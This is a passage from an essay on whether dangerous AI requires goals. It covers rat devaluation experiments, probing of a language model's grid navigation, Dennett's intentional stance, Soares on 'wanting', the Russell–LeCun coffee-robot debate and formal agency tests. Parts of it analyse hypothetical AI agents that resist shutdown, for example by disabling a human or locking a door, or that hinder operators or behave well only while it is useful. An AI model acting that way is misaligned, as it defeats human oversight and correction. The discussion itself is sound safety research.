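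Longer training changed the result. In experiments that Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned about a hundred rewards pressed less once the food made them ill. Rats that had earned about five hundred kept pressing about as much as rats with no aversion. Dickinson concluded that extended training had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

Okasha describes two criteria that Dickinson later proposed for goal-directed action. The animal's behaviour must depend on whether it currently wants the outcome and on whether the action causes the outcome. For example, if an experimenter arranges for food to follow a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha finds the causal criterion too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to work out what causes what.

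Devaluation is still a test of behaviour, in which the experimenter infers a representation from what a rat does in a carefully chosen situation. Simpler mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks cleverer than it is. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which take detours to reach their prey even when this means losing sight of it. They seem to plan a route, but experiments indicate that they choose each direction by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view.

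Both sides of the dispute about AI can use these experiments. Critics can point to the heavily trained rats, which show that practised behaviour can reliably produce an outcome without being controlled by a representation of that outcome. But those rats failed to adjust when circumstances changed. A defender of Bengio's claim can reply that an AI system made only of habits would be easy to outmanoeuvre for the same reason, and that a system becomes hard to stop when it can work out what a new fact means for what it is trying to achieve.

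### Why goals combine and behaviours do not

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) regard this ability to use new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. In their example, a runner who wants to avoid injury learns that regular stretching helps and starts to stretch, without first having to be rewarded for it. The goal also combines with other goals. If the runner also wants to run the Boston marathon, they will still go on practice runs but will lengthen them gradually.

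Combining behaviours does not have the same effect. Abel and Ho imagine a rat with a large piece of cheese ahead of it. In one situation it also wants a small blue cheese, and in another a small pink one. Suppose the blue cheese lies to the left of the direct path and the pink one to the right. The best route to the large and blue cheeses bends left, and the best route to the large and pink cheeses bends right. Averaging the two routes gives a straight line to the large cheese that misses both small ones.

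A rat that combined the goals would instead look for a route that reached all three pieces. This route might go left and then cross to the right, resembling neither of the original routes. Averaging the routes fails because a route doesn't contain the reason for its shape. A rat that doesn't know the bend to the left was for the blue cheese can't tell which part of the route to keep.

Abel and Ho do not claim that controlling behaviour and combining in this way are necessary and sufficient for having a goal, but these abilities provide evidence of a goal which good performance alone does not provide. A system that had practised each pair of cheeses a thousand times might excel at both tasks and still fail when asked to collect all three.

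Abel and Ho also distinguish the form of a goal from the behaviour it favours. Wanting to eat out less and wanting to cook at home more lead to much the same behaviour, but "cook at home more" is easier to plan with because a person can start by choosing a dish. The two goals are represented differently, but they may count as the same goal if goals are defined by behaviour. An engineer who searched a system for one description of an outcome could therefore miss an equivalent description in another form.

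### Looking for a goal inside a language model

Researchers can examine an artificial network more thoroughly than a rat's brain. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave the model a text map of a grid showing the walls, the model's position and the goal square, and it chose one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and in layout from open floors to mazes.

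The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. All its moves were optimal on open floors, but only 67% were in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model also fetched a key to unlock a door in its way in every trial that required one.

It did less well when the key was useless. With the door removed, it picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of trials. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt did not always override this association. Its behaviour is comparable to that of the heavily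 trained rats, although it usually ignored the key when there was no door.

Arghal and colleagues used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. One probe identified the contents of grid squares from activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning. Its accuracy was about 70%, and nearly 76% on 11-by-11 grids, where a simpler linear probe reached only 39%. The maps were blurred, with several squares around the true goal labelled as the goal, but the probe's top prediction for the goal's location was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. The maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

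On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on these decoded maps, as were about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The 58% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mistaken move would quite often fit an inaccurate map by luck. When the goal lies diagonally across open floor, two of the four possible moves are optimal.

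Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations recorded after the reasoning, it got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the next move right only 41.5% of the time, but it predicted longer sequences better than it did with the later activations. It got the first five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model seems to have a rough plan before it reasons and a firmer choice of next step afterwards.

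These results support part of the definition, since the model represents the marked square's location and carries information about its own coming moves. But representing the square's location is different from trying to reach it. A model prompted to avoid the square would need much the same representation. Similarly, reversing the sign of the evaluations in Bengio's chess program reverses what it pursues but leaves its knowledge of the board intact.

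The evidence that these states guide behaviour is weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal square was in a different place. This should have redirected the model if the probes had found the states that steer it. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when Arghal and colleagues replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing every layer at the text of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about how the model gets from the grid to its answer. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave open whether the states cause the behaviour.

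### The five cases

The robot that plans has a represented goal, while the ball has none. If someone changed the robot's stored description of the outcome, it would plan for the new outcome. If someone told it that a door was locked, it would take another route.

The thermostat is harder to classify. It compares its setting with the actual temperature and acts on the difference, which matches Okasha's simple description almost word for word. But it cannot use new information. If somebody reversed the wiring so that its "on" signal cooled the room, it would keep sending that signal as the room grew colder. It has a represented goal in the thinnest sense, but not by the standards of Woodfield, Dretske or the devaluation test. Its classification matters little to the dispute, since nobody proposes the thermostat as an example of a dangerous system without a goal.

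Natural selection plausibly has no represented goal, since nothing in the process represents an eye before eyes exist. Some philosophers hold that genes represent the body they help to build. On that view, a tadpole's genes would represent a frog, not whatever frogs may evolve into, so they still wouldn't give selection itself a goal.

The definition of a represented goal needs careful wording so that it excludes forecasts. A forecast of a bank's failure represents an outcome and may help to cause it, but does not guide the forecaster towards it. If depositors stopped reading forecasts, a forecaster who wanted the bank to fail would look for another way to frighten them, whereas one who wanted only to be accurate would lower the estimated chance of failure. The second forecaster still has a represented goal, which is accuracy. A program trained under consequence invariance might have no represented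 goal at all, depending on what its training had produced inside it.

### The queen that comes out early

The most serious objection to the representational definition is that people often attribute goals to a system when no particular part of it represents them. In Daniel Dennett's best-known example, from *Brainstorms* (1978), the designer of a chess program complained to him that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. Dennett accepted this description as accurate and useful for predicting how the program would play. Yet no part of the program encoded anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency emerged from many features that the programmers had put in for other reasons.

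Dennett was arguing against Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on inner representations. Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a system can follow a rule without representing it, but must represent the things the rule applies to. On his view, the chess program must represent the position on the board, but it need not contain a statement about getting its queen out early. This reply protects Fodor's theory of thought, but it concedes that the program can have something resembling a goal without representing it.

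A definition of goals as inner representations could include implicit goals. But if any stable tendency counts as a representation of its own result, then a ball rolling into a valley represents the bottom of the valley, and the definition no longer differs from a behavioural one. Requiring an explicit statement of the goal is too strict. A neural network contains no sentences about what it pursues, and neither, as far as anyone knows, does a cat's brain, but a pattern spread over thousands of connections could still represent an outcome.

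A better test is whether a pattern in the system works as a unit. If a researcher could alter the pattern to represent a different outcome, and the system then used everything it knew to reach that outcome, the pattern would be a represented goal, however widely it was spread through the system. Bengio's original requirement of a persistent state that records which goal was chosen also suggests this test. The chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early probably fails it. If the tendency comes from, for example, a bonus for pieces that can reach many squares, removing the bonus would also change how the program uses its bishops and rooks. The program has no separate setting for queens, and it would abandon an early queen move as soon as another move scored better.

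An implicit tendency of this kind can still be dangerous. An AI system might hinder its operators as a by-product of features its designers added for other reasons, and a search for a represented goal of resisting the operators would find nothing. This does not refute Bengio's claim, because the system might also have an ordinary represented goal, just as Dennett's chess program evaluates positions in order to win. Refuting the claim on this definition would require a system whose tendencies are all implicit, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early, and which is still capable enough to take control from people.

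A chess network that proposes moves without searching may be the closest familiar example of a system that steers outcomes without a represented goal, if its training has left no representation of winning inside it. It could beat a strong player. But if the rules changed so that the loser won, nobody could just tell the network, and it would keep playing to checkmate until somebody retrained it. To be dangerous, a system without a represented goal would need to have already learned responses to people's countermeasures in training, or be able to acquire new ones as fast as people changed their methods.

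## The case for equivocation: goals read off from behaviour

A strong chess network that never searches may contain no representation of winning, but a person who plays it will still lose, and the easiest way to predict this is to suppose that the network is trying to win. Defenders of Bengio's claim that danger needs goals can generalise from this case and argue that any process that reliably steers outcomes has a goal in the only sense that matters to anyone who has to predict or stop it. On this view, a critic who calls natural selection goalless is using "goal" more narrowly, for something inside a system, and has not contradicted the claim.

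This defence needs a definition of behavioural goals that doesn't attribute them to everything.

### Purpose as the correction of errors

The cyberneticists' *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* grew out of Wiener's war work with Bigelow. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, they were trying to build a device that forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. An anti-aircraft gunner can't examine the pilot's mind and has to go by the plane's movements. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to study every object this way, by relating the changes it makes in its surroundings to the outside events that affect it, without considering its internal structure.

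They define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not, and active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague and use examples to clarify it. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose too, but people can also fire it at random. The homing torpedo, by contrast, is purposeful in itself.

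Negative feedback makes the idea more exact. A thing has negative feedback if the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next, so that the gap tends to close. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. But they also count a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, even though the strike is too fast to correct on the way. Presumably the snake only needs a signal from the frog before it strikes.

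Feedback also explains some failures. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot even further the other way and miss. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compare such a machine to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. Neither reaches the goal, but an observer can tell what it was from the pattern of errors.

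Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought that this account attributed purpose too readily. His *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) notes that a motionless object shows "behaviour" on this definition if other things move around it. That is true but barely weakens the account, because a rock in a stream supplies no energy and corrects no errors, so its behaviour is not purposeful. The energy requirement also excludes the ball in the valley, since gravity drives it. In this respect the cybernetic definition is stricter than Flint's.

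Taylor's more serious objection was that it is hard to say what an inanimate thing's goal is without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A navy that wants to sink a ship might fire a torpedo that homes in on the noise of the ship's propellers. The feedback only turns the torpedo towards the loudest noise, so a louder decoy will lure it away. An observer who had never seen a decoy would have no reason to say that the torpedo's goal was the ship rather than the noise, except that the navy wanted to sink the ship. Behaviour can settle the question in this case, but only if somebody tries a decoy.

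When Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose of his own, he gave one based on beliefs and desires, which he said could be unconscious. This seems to make purpose depend on the system's internal states again. Daniel Dennett later tried to explain beliefs and desires themselves by their usefulness in prediction.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett proposed the intentional stance in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and gave its best-known statement a decade later in *True Believers*, where he distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. A chess computer can illustrate all three.

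Someone taking the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its exact state and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody could follow all the electrons. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the machine will work as its designers intended. With a copy of the program, they could trace the instructions and work out the machine's next move, as long as nothing had broken. Someone taking the intentional stance ignores the program as well.

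To take the intentional stance, an observer treats the computer as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe in its situation, such as where the pieces are and how they move, and what it ought to want, which is to win. They then predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires if those beliefs are true. If only one legal move avoids immediate checkmate, they can predict that move without knowing anything about the code. If this method reliably predicts a thing's behaviour, Dennett calls that thing an intentional system, and he holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being such a system.

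The obvious worry, which Dennett raises himself, is that the method works on everything, including the lectern he is speaking from. He supposes that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But everybody already knew the lectern would stay put, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit. He doesn't count the lectern as a believer, because the stance adds nothing to the prediction.

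By contrast, if we suppose that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and can tell roughly how warm it is, we can predict what the thermostat will do when someone opens a window, the sun comes out or guests arrive. This one assumption yields many predictions, some of which could have turned out false. Dennett therefore allows the thermostat a few very simple beliefs and desires. He accepts that they are barely about temperature, since an engineer could connect the same control mechanism to other equipment to regulate a train's speed. As a system gains more kinds of sensor and more ways to act, fewer interpretations fit it, and Dennett sees no sharp point at which real belief begins.

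Many people will find this too generous, because the design stance predicts a thermostat just as well. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter rule in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. A physiologist would probably find no mechanism that was common to all these episodes but absent from the rest of the animal's behaviour. The episodes all lead to food, though, so calling them attempts to get food gives an observer information that the physiology doesn't. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

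Bennett's rule suits the dispute about AI well because it attributes goals to roughly the systems that worry people, without requiring anyone to find a representation inside them. A system that reaches an outcome by one fixed route is usually easy to stop, because people can block the route. A system that reaches it by many unrelated routes is harder to stop, and its behaviour also makes little sense unless an observer asks what it is for, so the rule attributes a goal to it.

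Dennett also argues that the stance is more than a shortcut for people who don't know enough physics. He imagines a Martian who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth, competing with a human who overhears a woman on the telephone to her husband. The husband says he will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside the house and that two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, and thinks the human's success miraculous. The human's prediction would still hold if a road were closed or the husband went to a different shop. The Martian can work out what happens in each of these cases, but misses what they have in common.

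Modern neural networks give a further reason to use the intentional stance. Somebody can predict what a traditional chess program will do by tracing the instructions its engineers wrote, but a neural network's behaviour comes from training, which leaves no such instructions to trace. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the stance is the best tool available for explaining how large language models behave. That may change if researchers learn to interpret networks better. Until then, a safety engineer who refused to attribute a goal to a system before finding a representation of it would often be unable to predict what the system would do next.

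### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, used a behavioural notion of wanting to answer people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that those who had predicted dangerous agents should change their minds. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long projects, such as large-scale novel engineering, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not wanting much.

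Soares says an AI system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what happens inside the system. In an example he adapts from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would have good reason to talk as though it had a goal.

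Soares argues that anyone who carries out a long project in the real world will meet unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched targets at each obstacle would seldom finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target, which is what he means by "wanting".

Soares adds that a system's target need not be the one its trainers had in mind. Early humans behaved as if they wanted as many descendants as possible, but the invention of birth control showed that they had been pursuing other things that used to go along with having descendants. He concludes that a system that is good at removing obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles too.

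The first part of this argument is nearly true by definition, as Soares himself says, but the conclusion about shutdown is not. One reader of the post pointed out that a chess program will do nothing if its opponent turns the board over or refuses to move its pieces. The program pursues checkmate through every legal reply but overcomes no other kind of obstacle. Knowing that a system has a behavioural goal therefore tells us little until we know which obstacles it can overcome. The inference to shutdown is more plausible for a system that manages a building project, because other people's plans would get in its way every day and it would have to be good at dealing with them.

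The strongest objection came from a reader who described a system that is good at identifying which action would produce the most of some outcome X, and perhaps equally good at doing so for Y. If a user can redirect it by typing a different request, then people control what it wants, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk assume that they can't. The reader accused Soares of equivocating between two senses of "want". In the first, whatever completes a task wanted to complete it, while in the second, a system wants something only if it would keep that aim even if its users tried to change it. Soares defines wanting in the first sense, but the danger comes from the second. Defenders of behavioural goals can therefore be accused of equivocating, just as they accuse their critics.

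Another reader suggested that Soares could reply by treating the language model and whatever program acts on its answers as a single system, as Bengio and colleagues do with their own predictor. This is a good reason to examine whole systems, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The owner of the larger system may still be able to redirect it with a new request, and safety depends on whether the system would allow this.

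Soares has argued elsewhere that nobody can avoid the problem by asking an AI system for a finished plan and carrying it out themselves. A plan for a programme of biological experiments would need instructions for every possible sequence of results, and would soon be too big to write down. Either the plan has to let a reasoner look at the results and decide what to do next, or people have to go back to the system at every step.

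A third reader was happy to have a person check the work at every step. Suppose a company wants an AI system to complete a six-month project, and trains it by having a person look at each hour's work and rate how well it seems to serve the project. The system might then want only to do an hour's work that the reviewer will like, and the project could still get finished. The company, its reviewers and the system would together steer towards an outcome six months away, though the system itself would have no goal beyond the hour. The reader conceded that such training might be less efficient. But if it works at all, long projects do not require an AI system with long-term behavioural goals.

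Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, later reviewed Soares's post and thought its main insight was correct but not new. Some investors complain that AI systems can't pursue a long project on their own, and some safety researchers are relieved by the same limitation, so progress for the investors is bad news for the researchers. But Byrnes denied that disaster follows. An AI system could want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity, as people do, and the second desire could prevail whenever the two conflict.

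### The coffee robot

A public argument in 2019 shows how easily two people can use different senses of a word like "drive". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook thread. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps, such as preventing anyone from switching them off. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, had shared an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not produce such a drive any more than horns do.

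Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions change its situation and earn it rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Let *p* be the chance that the human switches the agent off before it delivers the coffee, and let the reward for delivery be 1. The agent's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button first, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero and pressing carries no penalty. Russell stressed that nobody had given the agent hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

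LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. He is right that a safeguard is easy to add in the model. It might be a penalty *c* for pressing the button. Pressing is then worth 1 − *c*, so the agent presses only if *c* is smaller than *p*, and a penalty equal to the value of the coffee always prevents it.

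But suppose the agent can also lock the kitchen door to keep the human out. If nobody has thought to penalise locking the door, doing so is worth 1, and the agent does it. Zador unintentionally gave a similar example. He argued that killing people would rarely be the robot's best strategy, since they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, added that there are too many such exceptions to write them all into an objective.

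Part of the quarrel was over the meaning of "self-preservation". LeCun had told the BBC that engineers would not build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation, and Russell had called this "mathematically false". LeCun is right that nobody has to build in self-preservation as an instinct, but Russell is right that a robot without that instinct can still act to stay switched on.

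Clearing up the ambiguity did not end the argument. LeCun said he understood Russell's point, but they still disagreed about whether people could write adequate safeguards and correct their mistakes in time. Bengio, who moderated the discussion, thought the main question was whether people can deal with machines whose objectives don't quite match human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving this, while Russell was not.

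Russell's example shows why one might prefer to define goals by behaviour, though it does not show that danger can arise without goals, because he gives his agent the objective of fetching coffee. The solution to such a small model is a table that lists the best action in each situation. A robot could follow the table, and disable the human, without containing anything that represented coffee. The human would have been safer treating the robot as something that wanted to deliver coffee and would remove whatever got in the way, even though a critic could call it goalless because it has no represented goal.

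LeCun, though, said something in the thread that supports the other side. The AI systems of the time, he said, learned an objective in advance and then carried out their task without regard to it, so they could not depart from what they had learned. The robot with the table fits this description. It is dangerous in the one kitchen its designers modelled, but if someone moved the off switch to a place not in the table, the robot could not adapt, just as the chess network could not adapt to a change of rules.

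### What the behavioural reading costs

On the behavioural reading, most of the processes that critics cite as steering without a goal do have one, and Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance towards natural selection. But a system then counts as having no goals only if it steers nothing, which is hard to establish.

Testing provides only limited assurance. Suppose engineers try a system in 3,000 situations chosen at random and never see it steer towards a harmful outcome. If it did so in one situation in a thousand, the chance of never seeing it in the tests would be about 5% (0.999^3,000). The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, but only for situations like the ones they sampled. A system that thousands of companies use every day will meet many other situations, including some in which it could do things that no test allowed.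 The engineers also have to know what to look for. People who had only seen the torpedo chase ships would not have noticed that it was chasing noise.

A more basic difficulty is that useful systems steer outcomes, if only through the people who use them. A navigation app makes drivers more likely to arrive early, and a program that reads scans accurately makes patients more likely to recover if doctors act on its reports.

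Engineers who accept the behavioural reading therefore can't aim to remove goals. They have to specify which outcomes a system must not steer towards, and which obstacles, such as an operator with an off switch, it must not overcome. LawZero already took this approach in its work of July 2026, when it fixed a particular harm and asked how likely a predictor was to cause it. Such a standard doesn't mention goals, so engineers could apply it equally well to a system that everybody agreed had none.

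## Formal tests for goals, and the view that the answer depends on the observer

Two people can agree that a thermostat tends to keep a room at 20 degrees and still disagree about whether that temperature is its goal. Dennett's rule is that the intentional stance must improve prediction, but the rule doesn't specify by how much or compared with what. Three groups of researchers, each including people at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, have tried to answer those questions with formulas.

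### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that leads straight from what a system senses to what it does, such as "if the room is too cold, switch on". An agent description names an outcome and predicts that the system will do whatever best brings it about, apart from occasional mistakes. An observer who starts with even odds and then watches the system should believe that it is an agent with probability

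P(agent | *y*, *x*) = *A* / (*A* + *B*),

where *x* is everything the system has sensed and *y* is everything it has done. *A* is the probability that the agent descriptions gave to this behaviour, averaged over all the goals the observer considers, with more weight on the goals that seemed likelier beforehand. *B* is the same kind of average over the device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device descriptions let each move depend only on the previous move and on what was in the square ahead, which still allowed about 280 trillion rules. The test classed a triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, at odds of more than 250 million to one. It classed one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, at about 940 to one. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have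 been enough, but the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one, because a simple reactive rule would hardly ever have reached it.

The test also classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" describes the triangle as simply as saying that it wants to avoid walls. This result is less informative than it looks, because the agent descriptions included only four goals, one for each balloon, and avoiding walls was not among them.

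The method does not require an agent to plan. One of the networks in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short, so Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing the network as an agent. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because "switch on when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

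The observer's assumptions can reverse the conclusion. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the observer assumes that agents sometimes change their goals, the odds are about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent. If the observer assumes that agents never change their goals, the odds are about a trillion to one that it is a device.

A set of device descriptions that included every possible computer program would cause a different problem, because some of those programs work out what an agent would do and then do it. The description of an agent as a device would then be only as long as such a program, however long the behaviour went on. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute, which makes the verdict depend on computing time as well as on the behaviour.

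### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and watching it do so would not reveal that the fit was an accident. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, whereas a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently.

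To make this exact, they pair every variable in a causal model with its mechanism, the rule that determines the variable from its causes. Let *D* be what the system does and *U* an outcome, and let *R*(*D*) and *R*(*U*) be their mechanisms. The main condition for *D* to be a decision aimed at *U* is that

P(*R*(*D*) | do(*R*(*U*) = *a*)) ≠ P(*R*(*D*) | do(*R*(*U*) = *b*))

for some rules *a* and *b*, with the other mechanisms held fixed. "Do" means that an experimenter sets the rule instead of merely observing it. In words, changing how the outcome comes about changes the system's way of acting. The difference must remain when *U* no longer affects anything else, which shows that the system pursues *U* for its own sake. It must also disappear when *D* no longer affects anything, which shows that the system was responding to the consequences of its actions.

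Their example is a mouse on ice, which moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore reaches the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. It will also go left if the cheese is still on the right 90% of the time but the mouse slips 75% of the time. But if the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it stands, it will stop responding to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

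The test can expose influence that a designer has overlooked. Tom Everitt, who also worked on *Discovering Agents*, had earlier proposed with other colleagues a way to stop a recommendation program from pushing people towards extreme views. They would reward the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model would change, and so would the program's recommendations. By this test, the program still influences its users in a goal-directed way.

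Whether a system counts as an agent often depends on whether the observer includes the process that made it. If someone makes a heater cool the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, a network that has finished learning is usually not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. The Go network that Orseau and colleagues would describe as an agent probably fails this test unless the observer includes its training.

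### How much better than a guess

Two of the researchers behind *Discovering Agents* later found a fault in it. An observer can model the same mouse with or without separate variables for mechanisms, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. With others they proposed a measure that avoids this and gives a number instead of a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define the goal-directedness of a behaviour π towards a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, as

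max over *q* in *Q* of E[ Σ ( log *q*(*D* | *S*) − log 1/*n* ) ].

*D* is an action, *S* is what the system observes before it acts, and *n* is the number of available actions. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what it actually does. *Q* is a set of models of something that pursues the outcome, at every skill level from hopeless to perfect. For each level of success, *Q* contains the most random behaviour that achieves it, so the models add no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and skill. The formula measures how much better the best-fitting model predicts the system's actions than a uniform guess would.

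Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and moves one way or the other. The best model is the one in which the mouse goes towards the cheese with its actual probability *p*. With logarithms to base two, the formula then becomes

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.5, both logarithms are −1 and the score is 0 bits, so assuming that the mouse wants cheese does not help predict its moves. If *p* is 0.9, the logarithms are −0.152 and −3.322, and the score is 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53 bits. If *p* is 1, the model predicts every move and the score is 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their perfect mouse scores 0.69, and a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, equivalent to 0.28 bits.

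A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. The measure reflects how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident, but doesn't distinguish pursuing the cheese from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give avoidance a negative score.

In a small grid world, they also computed the best route to a goal area between one and four squares long. The route scored 37.8 for reaching a one-square area but only 18.9 for a four-square area, because many other routes also end in the larger area, which makes reaching it weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted the route, the four-square case scored about 35. The route always led to the nearest squares, so a narrower goal fitted it better than the one they had used to compute it.

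They also prove that if a system's actions affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, the system scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's outcome. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without looking far ahead. But a high score for a state of affairs doesn't show whether it is a final goal of the system or a step towards something else.

The score also applies only to the situations in which somebody measured it. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that always turned left would score a full bit even if it had never noticed the cheese. The test in *Discovering Agents* would detect this by moving the cheese. The problem is worse for capable systems. Arghal and colleagues warn that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as AI systems improve, because a system with other aims may behave well as long as that is useful to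 it.

### The ball, the thermostat and the robot

All three tests can recognise the robot that plans. It resembles the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, and it takes another route if somebody tells it that a door now opens only one way. If it makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, and only one route is best, it scores the maximum of 20 bits on the measure from MacDermott and colleagues. But if the robot's owner names a different destination each day, an observer who records only where it ends up may give it a score close to zero, since no single destination predicts its moves. MacDermott and colleagues say that in such cases the observer has to include the instruction in the measured outcome.

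The ball counts as a device under the test in *Agents and Devices*. Orseau and colleagues note that "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do, and the same applies to a ball on a slope. The ball also does not adapt when the consequences of rolling downhill change. If a conveyor belt at the bottom of the valley carried everything back up to the ridge, the ball would still roll onto it.

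The ball can, however, score as high as the perfect mouse on the measure from MacDermott and colleagues. Suppose someone releases it equally often on the left and right slopes, and an observer counts the direction it rolls as its action. The ball always rolls right from the left slope and left from the right slope, so it scores 1 bit for getting closer to the bottom. Another observer could object that the ball has only one possible action in each position, in which case *n* is 1 and the score is 0. The formula does not determine which observer is right, because whoever applies it chooses what counts as a possible action. An observer who denies that the ball has real alternatives because gravity determines its path would have to say the same of the robot, since its program determines its moves just as strictly.

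The thermostat scores 1 bit in the same way if it always switches the heater correctly. It still scores 1 bit for a single decision after someone makes the heater cool the room, because it then makes the wrong choice every time. A uniform guess is therefore too weak a baseline to separate a goal from a tendency. The observer can distinguish the ball from the robot only by comparing the agent description with a good mechanical one, or by changing the consequences of the system's actions.

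### No fact to find

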